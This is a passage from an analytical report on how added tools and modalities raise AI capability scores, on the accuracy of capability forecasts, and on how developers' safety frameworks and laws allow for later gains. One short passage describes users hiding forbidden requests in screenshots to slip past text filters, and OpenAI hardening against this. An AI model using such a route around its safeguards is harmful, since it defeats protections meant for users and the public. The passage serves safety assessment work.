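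Separate indices for each field show some of these differences. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. The method puts every field on the same scale as the general index, so it can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering.

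A model with a high general score can also do poorly on practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Computer use lagged by about two years

The best evidence on how fields differ is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

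| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | At a similar rate |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

If the horizon for software was 100 minutes, the horizon for computer use was between 1 and 2.5 minutes, or 40 to 100 times shorter. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which at four months each gives the lag of just under two years.

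The estimates for computer use are rough because the benchmarks gave only an overall percentage for each model, so METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It used the average from its own software tasks, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-minute horizon would then complete half of all two-minute tasks and 35% of four-minute tasks. If success in computer use falls faster or more slowly, the true horizon could be quite different.

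Poor image reading may be only part of the reason for the lag. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that models often chose the right action but clicked in the wrong place. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where models worked from a text version of each web page, so something other than vision must have limited them there.

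METR could not calculate a useful horizon for video because the length of a video had little to do with how hard the questions were. A question about an hour-long video can take only one or two steps to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

Computer use has improved a lot since then. Epoch AI once put the best systems at a little over 40% on OSWorld, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. On a later version, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra was also faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for Sol. These are the models' running times, not the time a person would need, so they can't be converted into a time horizon or show whether the lag has shrunk. METR still expects horizons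 to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

### Easy questions about pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google, 2026) provides more recent evidence of a lag. It tested 18 models on 544 short prompts that most people would find easy. For one prompt, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

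The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the versions in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

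Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd, so the 73% doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The figure also depends on how many of the prompts test perception. The weaker effect of extra reasoning is more informative, because longer reasoning helped accelerate progress in 2024. If it helps perception less, perception will tend to lag in the models that improve fastest at other skills.

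A possible explanation is that the image encoder can lose small details, which the model can't recover by reasoning for longer. It would need a sharper view, which it could get, for example, by using code to enlarge part of the image. That would fit the large gains from code on VIALS, the benchmark of laboratory images.

### One weak skill, many scores

A weak skill limits the score on every task that depends on it. Checking a gel, following a circuit diagram and operating a program on a screen all require reading an image correctly. Suppose a model does that 30% of the time in each kind of work and succeeds at everything else 60%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. If the two parts are independent, it completes 18%, 24% and 27% of the tasks. If a new version reads images correctly 90% of the time and is otherwise the same, it completes 54%, 72% and 81%.

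All three scores triple together. A forecaster who had extended a separate trend for each benchmark would have been wrong on all three for the same reason, so averaging the forecasts would not have cancelled the errors. A lagging skill therefore deserves attention in a forecast, because the rest of the model is already good enough for improving that skill to make a large difference.

But image reading may not be a single skill. Counting cells, matching a number to the right resistor and clicking on a small button could each need different training. In that case the scores would rise one after another instead of jumping together.

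### A ceiling for laboratory images

VIALS allows a rough estimate of how much better image reading could add. The best models scored 26.5%, so they failed 73.5% of the time. Lau and colleagues attribute between 83% and 93% of failures, depending on the model, to misreading the image. If all of those became correct answers, the score would be

26.5 + 0.83 × 73.5 = 87.5%, or 26.5 + 0.93 × 73.5 = 94.9%.

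That gives a ceiling of about 88% to 95%. It is a ceiling because it assumes that a model makes no later mistakes once it has read an image correctly. Lau and colleagues recorded only one main cause for each failed task, so a task recorded as a misreading could also have failed on the calculation or the biology.

The same figures allow a more realistic estimate. On the lower assumption, 61 of every 100 attempts fail at reading and 12.5 fail for other reasons. The model therefore gets past the reading stage 39 times and answers correctly in 26.5 of those, or 68%. On the higher assumption, the share is 84%. If the tasks that models now misread are no harder in their later steps, perfect reading would give a score of 68% to 84%. They may well be harder, which would make the score lower.

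Neither estimate is a forecast, because neither gives a date and both assume that misreading is eliminated, when a new model might fix only a small part of it. Both also rely on the shaky classification of the errors. If some supposed misreadings were gaps in biological knowledge, better vision would raise scores less.

Replacing the images with written descriptions, as in SeePhys, could test the ceiling with current models. Here an expert would write the descriptions, including the positions and darkness of the bands on a gel or the values on a plot. A score near 80% with the descriptions would show that reading the images was the main obstacle. A score near 40% would mean that most of the supposed reading errors had another cause.

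It is hard to describe an image without answering the question. If the task is to count the cells, an accurate description includes the answer, so the test should use only questions that require a further step beyond describing the image. Experts could also write their descriptions before seeing the question, though they might then leave out a detail needed to answer it. A second expert could check for this by trying to answer from the description alone.

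### How wrong have forecasts been?

Epoch AI's study of acceleration also tested how well eight kinds of curve forecast progress. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record, compared its predictions with the later results, and repeated the process with more data. Their main test looked six months ahead. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, were most accurate on three of the four measures. But a forecaster could draw the line for reasoning models only after those models had appeared. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well, so the method couldn't settle how fast progress will be.

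The published trend lines show how far off a forecast can be when something new arrives. Extending the line for models without long reasoning gives an index score of about 138 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and about 144 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The forecasts would have been about 12 and 19 points too low, or roughly two and three years of progress at the old rate.

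Forecasts are much more accurate between such changes. The line for reasoning models, which Epoch AI fitted to records up to June 2026, was within about a point of GPT-6 Astra's score three months later. But Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, above the trend, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. The leading time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. At one doubling every four months, the faster pace METR had noticed in 2024, it would have reached about 32 hours. METR reported up to 27 hours, though on newer and harder tasks. That is almost four times the long-run forecast and close to the faster one.

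None of these forecasts includes a separate term for a new input or tool. They extrapolate the combined effect of all past changes, including any added tools. To forecast the effect of an addition, researchers would need to test several generations of models with and without it under the same conditions. They could then see whether the gap in scores grows or shrinks as models improve.

### Can anyone predict the next one?

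There is a good case that gains of this kind are predictable. Researchers usually demonstrate an addition before it becomes a product, and benchmarks show which skills are holding models back. Once a benchmark exists, developers can train against it, and METR points out that this works especially well for tasks that are cheap to run and score. Computer use followed this pattern. Researchers built tests on which models did badly, and scores then rose quickly. The same reasoning suggests that the next gain will come from more accurate image reading.

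The case that the size and timing of gains are hard to predict is just as strong. The size depends on how good the rest of the model is, which may not show in its score before the addition, and the harness can affect the score more than the new ability does. Timing also depends on decisions inside companies, so benchmark trends could not have predicted when OpenAI would release GPT-4's image input. Long reasoning, the largest surprise in the record, was neither a new input nor a new tool, so a forecaster with a complete list of both would still have missed it.

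METR says it doesn't know whether fields with short horizons will catch up or stagnate, and its comparison included very few of them. Suppose image reading is 50 times behind software, as computer use was. If its horizon doubles every four months, it will reach software's early-2025 level in just under two years. If it doubles every 20 months, as it did for Tesla's self-driving software, it will take more than nine years.

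## Should risk assessments allow for such gains in advance?

Risk assessments should allow for these gains when a later addition could plausibly raise a model's capabilities to a dangerous level and the developer could not then withdraw or restrict the model. For models kept on the developer's own servers, retesting promptly after an addition can give much of the same protection with less delay. The larger developers mostly promise to test with the tools that exist today, but few explain how they allow for later ones.

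### What OpenAI concluded about each addition

OpenAI considered the effect of tools before it released GPT-4. For the March 2023 system card, an outside tester connected GPT-4 to search engines and chemistry software and used the combination to find compounds for sale that were similar to a known drug. The test showed that tools could help the model with a kind of search that people might misuse, but it did not measure how much they helped.

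Images got less attention. In its card for GPT-4's image input six months later, OpenAI carried over its earlier assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It justified testing less by saying that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" in those areas, a claim it did not base on a test.

The card gives the claim some indirect support. Outside experts found that GPT-4 could extract complex information from scientific figures, but it sometimes merged neighbouring labels or missed mathematical symbols. It also misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. These mistakes make the model a poor guide to dangerous chemistry, but that conclusion would not apply to a later model that reads images well. By July 2024, OpenAI thought the question worth testing and had announced the Los Alamos study of vision and voice in the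 laboratory.

Image input also created a risk that capability scores don't measure. Users could put a forbidden request in a screenshot, where filters designed for text would miss it. OpenAI converted a collection of known text attacks into screenshots and strengthened its safeguards before release. Adding a feature can therefore make a model more dangerous by weakening its protections, even if the model gains no new knowledge or abilities.

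In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, which gave an early version of the reasoning model o3 a web browser and a Python tool. OpenAI rated it medium risk in all four categories it then tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It was the first OpenAI model rated medium in cybersecurity. The rules at the time allowed OpenAI to deploy models rated medium or below.

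The browser and the stronger model arrived together, so the change in rating doesn't show which was responsible. OpenAI attributed the progress of its o-series models to their ability to reason for longer. The hacking tests were especially hard to interpret because they used competition problems, and a model with a browser could sometimes find the published solution. OpenAI therefore also calculated a generous score that included the attempts affected by leaked solutions, and even that stayed below the high-risk threshold. This ruled out high risk with the browser OpenAI had tested, but a better browser could still change the result.

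### Did tools push ChatGPT agent over the line?

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined deep research with a visual browser, a terminal and access to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but took the precaution because earlier models were already close to the threshold and several small gains could together be enough to reach it.

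The tools explain at most part of the last step. With browsing, the agent did no better than earlier models on SecureBio's virology questions, though browsing helped somewhat on questions about tacit knowledge. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored highest of the models tested but below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio's testers found that the agent performed at about o3's level unless a task required gathering and analysing many sources.

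The agent answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which would tend to exaggerate the difference. Other results may have understated the agent's ability. During SecureBio's testing, a product change made the agent start answering after one short step instead of a long series of searches. The testers had not changed what they asked, but the agent's scores on parts of two other tests fell below o3's.

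In cybersecurity the agent performed about as well as o3. OpenAI focused on runs without browsing so that the agent could not look up solutions. But a real attacker would have the browser, so these runs also excluded any other help browsing could give. Testers need unpublished problems to include that help without letting the agent look up solutions.

### A stronger model changed the 2026 rating

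OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the gravest risks, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and requires safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

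OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, concluded that Astra had reached that level.

The most likely explanation is that Astra is a stronger model than Sol. OpenAI tested both on browser flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software much more often than Sol, wrote far fewer tokens, and found two previously unknown flaws. On an older public version of the test, which supplies debugging tools, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort. That score may be too high, because on one task Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one.

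OpenAI's rating still takes tools into account. OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and one of the 2025 framework's conditions for Critical refers to a "tool-augmented model". But the change from High to Critical came with a model that used tools better.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical, even though it had specialised tools in several of the tests for Critical capability. In one test, it was given Python, web search and 5,000 laboratory measurements, and had to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Astra is a better general model than Sol, but with the same tools its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the real results, compared with 0.529 for Sol. Both scores were below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.600, which it set with advice from experts.

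The card also includes a deliberate margin for refusals. Astra refused many questions about tacit knowledge in biology and scored 63.3%, below the warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure probably lies between the two, and OpenAI used the higher one. It made no similar numerical adjustment for tools that might appear later, although it describes all its results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

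### Four policies

One policy is to test with the best tools available now. OpenAI's framework calls for the best existing scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI also adjusts the testing effort to the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release. Such tests would detect most of the gains described in earlier sections if the testers chose the right harness, but they can't detect gains from tools that don't exist yet.

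A developer can also test again whenever it adds a tool or modality. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when significant new features make the old one no longer reasonably applicable. But someone has to judge whether a feature is significant before anyone has measured its effect, as OpenAI did in its footnote about image input. Outsiders can also connect a model to a new tool without telling the developer, so a company would need to test on a fixed schedule as well as when it adds features.

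The third option is a safety buffer, which triggers protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level. It is the only one of the four that allows for tools that don't exist yet. It also depends on an estimate that is hard to make, as past gains show.

Finally, a developer or government can limit access to the tools themselves. OpenAI ran deep research's Python tool without an internet connection. It restricted ChatGPT agent's terminal to a few kinds of download, mainly to stop malicious web pages from stealing data. For Astra, it monitors every external run that uses tools and runs a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity work.

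Limits of this kind work best when the tool is hard to get. OpenAI points out that governments tightly control access to the material needed for a nuclear weapon and the facilities for enriching it, so better advice from a model would not remove the main obstacle. Anyone can install a code interpreter for free, so nobody can control access to it in the same way.

A company that tests every three months needs a smaller buffer for future gains than one that tests every year, because fewer new tools will appear between tests. Retesting shortens the time a newly dangerous model operates without protection, but it can't undo harm from the weeks before the test.

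### How large should a buffer be?

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test. A company has three models, which score 35, 48 and 55 with today's best tools. Its experts think tools introduced before the next test have a 60% chance of adding 3 points, a 30% chance of adding 10, and a 10% chance of adding 20.

The model scoring 35 can't reach 60 under any of these forecasts. The model scoring 48 reaches it only with the 20-point gain, which has a 10% chance. The model scoring 55 reaches it with a gain of 10 or 20 points, and the chance of one or the other is 40%.

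Protecting a model costs $10 million in safeguards and delay, and we assume for simplicity that it prevents all the harm. The table gives the total expected cost of each buffer under two assumptions about how much harm one unprotected model does if it crosses the threshold.

| Buffer | Protection starts at | Models protected | Expected cost if harm is $50 million | Expected cost if harm is $200 million |
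|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 57 | None | $25 million | $100 million |
| 10 points | 50 | The one at 55 | $15 million | $30 million |
| 20 points | 40 | Those at 48 and 55 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 30 points | 30 | All three | $30 million | $30 million |

With the smallest buffer, the company saves the cost of protection but accepts a 40% chance of harm from its best model and a 10% chance from the next. With the largest, it spends $10 million to protect a model that none of the forecast gains would make dangerous. The best buffer is 10 points if the harm is $50 million and 20 points if it is $200 million. A company that used the average forecast gain, 6.8 points, as its buffer would protect only its best model, which is too little if the harm is $200 million.

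When the potential harm is catastrophic, a small error in the forecast can change which buffer is best. Suppose the harm is $10 billion and the experts overlooked a 1% chance of a 25-point gain. The model at 35 would then have a 1% chance of reaching 60, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Protection would cost only $10 million, so the 30-point buffer that looked wasteful would be the best of the four.

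In practice, one buffer would not suit every test. Code added 41 points to Claude Opus 5's score on laboratory images, while tools added at most one point to gpt-oss-120b's score on graduate-level science questions. A 20-point buffer would have been too small for the first test and far too large for the second. It makes more sense to set a separate buffer for each test, based on the gaps between several recent models' scores with and without tools. Converting those gaps into compute-equivalent gains would not remove the need for separate buffers, because those estimates also vary widely from test to test.

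A buffer in percentage points can also fail for a model that scores close to zero. In the ten-step task, image input raised one model's score from 3.9% to 34.9%. If the danger level were 30%, adding a 20-point buffer to the first score would have given 23.9%, which is still below it. Partial credit for completed steps would have given a better warning.

### What the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 developers with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. One criterion was how a developer accounts for later enhancements, such as fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools.

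| Developer | Thorough elicitation in current tests | Regular schedule of tests | Allowance for later enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Median of all 12 | 37.5% | 5% | 5% |

The other six developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and xAI) scored 0% on later enhancements. The medians suggest that developers have thought much more about testing with current tools than about what future tools might add. Ten of the 12 also scored 10% or less on monitoring external changes, such as a fall in the cost of getting dangerous performance out of a model.

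These scores are for written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has published. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. OpenAI's framework, which scored 0% for regular testing, has no fixed schedule but does call for new tests after significant changes. Those tests could catch a new OpenAI feature sooner than a six-monthly test would, though a schedule is better at catching tools that outsiders build.

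Anthropic's policy accounts for widely accessible enhancements and specifies the interval between tests in terms of both time and growth in computing. Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months to find out what fine-tuning and tools have added. The review first appeared in December 2025, and Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026, so Anthropic's commitments may have changed.

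Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 comes closer to a buffer. It provides for early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. The company also says it may update its safeguards based on what it learns after release.

OpenAI calls any single round of testing a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to include this uncertainty in its assessments. Its framework gives no figure for how much to add, but it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. Starting early is useful because safeguards take time to build and preparing them need not delay a release.

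### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in the April 2025 version of the framework. Two months earlier, the company had rated deep research medium risk for persuasion, but noted that the system was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign. It was already reconsidering how to assess the risk, since real influence operations depend on repeated exposure and wide distribution as well as the quality of an argument.

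OpenAI explained that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To address persuasion, it would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the revised framework as a whole.

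As a result, a voice or an avatar that made a model much more persuasive would not by itself take the model past any threshold in the framework. The evidence is too weak to show that voice or avatars will have this effect. But if they do, OpenAI's rules against political use would not measure the gain, and someone who ignored those rules could still benefit from it.

OpenAI also abolished the low and medium ratings, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI said the two levels had played no practical part in its decisions, but they did give outsiders some warning. In February 2025, the ratings showed that deep research had moved up a level in cybersecurity. Under the new system, outsiders would learn only that it was below High, unless OpenAI described the change in words.

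A year later, OpenAI partly restored persuasion to the risks it covers. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This framework covers harmful manipulation, among other risks.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for possible improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, so signatories could choose very different ones.

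California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies more on public disclosure. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

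This arrangement may discourage precise promises, because a commitment to a 20-point buffer is easier to break than a promise to "consider" later enhancements. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to state and justify a margin for each dangerous capability. They would not need to set the margins themselves.

### Is anticipation worth the delay?

One reason to allow for such gains in advance is that most additions are cheap compared with training a model. Even if only one developer can train a leading model, thousands of people can build a harness for it, and some will try methods that the developer's testers never considered.

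Critics can reply that most of these efforts add little. Gains from tools are often narrow, and browsing did not improve ChatGPT agent's score in virology. A company that had assumed every new tool would raise every dangerous skill would have been wrong most of the time. Those mistakes would have delayed models that people could have used for medicine or for defending computer systems.

Even if gains are limited to certain skills, they are still a reason to include margins for those skills. A developer could require evidence that a particular kind of tool helps with a particular skill before adding a margin for it, and remove the margin if tests of the next few models found no gain. A finding that a tool did not help may not hold for later models, which may use the same tool much better, as the larger Toolformer models did.

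A deeper objection is that test scores do not directly measure risk. In the Active Site trial, models that did very well on written virology questions gave novices no clear advantage in completing the main laboratory tasks. Experts who tried ChatGPT agent warned that its mistakes could set back someone with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. Adding a margin to a test score could therefore raise an estimate of danger that is already too high.

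That is a good reason to base thresholds on trials with people wherever possible, but a weaker reason to ignore later additions, because such trials become outdated too. Real-world performance can rise after an assessment, and measuring it again takes much longer than repeating a written test. The Active Site trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

If another company has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, delaying a second one may prevent little additional harm. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in that situation, under several conditions, and Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in Anthropic's policy. They warn that standards could fall across the industry if every company measures itself against its competitors. Requiring all developers to apply a margin would reduce this pressure, because a voluntary margin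 puts the most careful company at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that allowing for gains in advance doesn't always mean delaying a release. In February the company wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. It increased its work on safeguards, and in July it released ChatGPT agent with those safeguards active. Since OpenAI never established that the agent had crossed the threshold, the safeguards may have been unnecessary. They made the product more restrictive for some users, but the company still released it.

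The argument is strongest for models whose weights a company releases publicly. If a new tool makes a closed model dangerous, the developer can disconnect the tool, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can do none of this. A missing modality may also be only a temporary limit, because anyone with the weights of a text-only model such as gpt-oss can add image input with light fine-tuning. Before releasing weights, a company should therefore test the model with the inputs and tools that others could easily add, and leave a larger safety margin than it would for a model it can still change.
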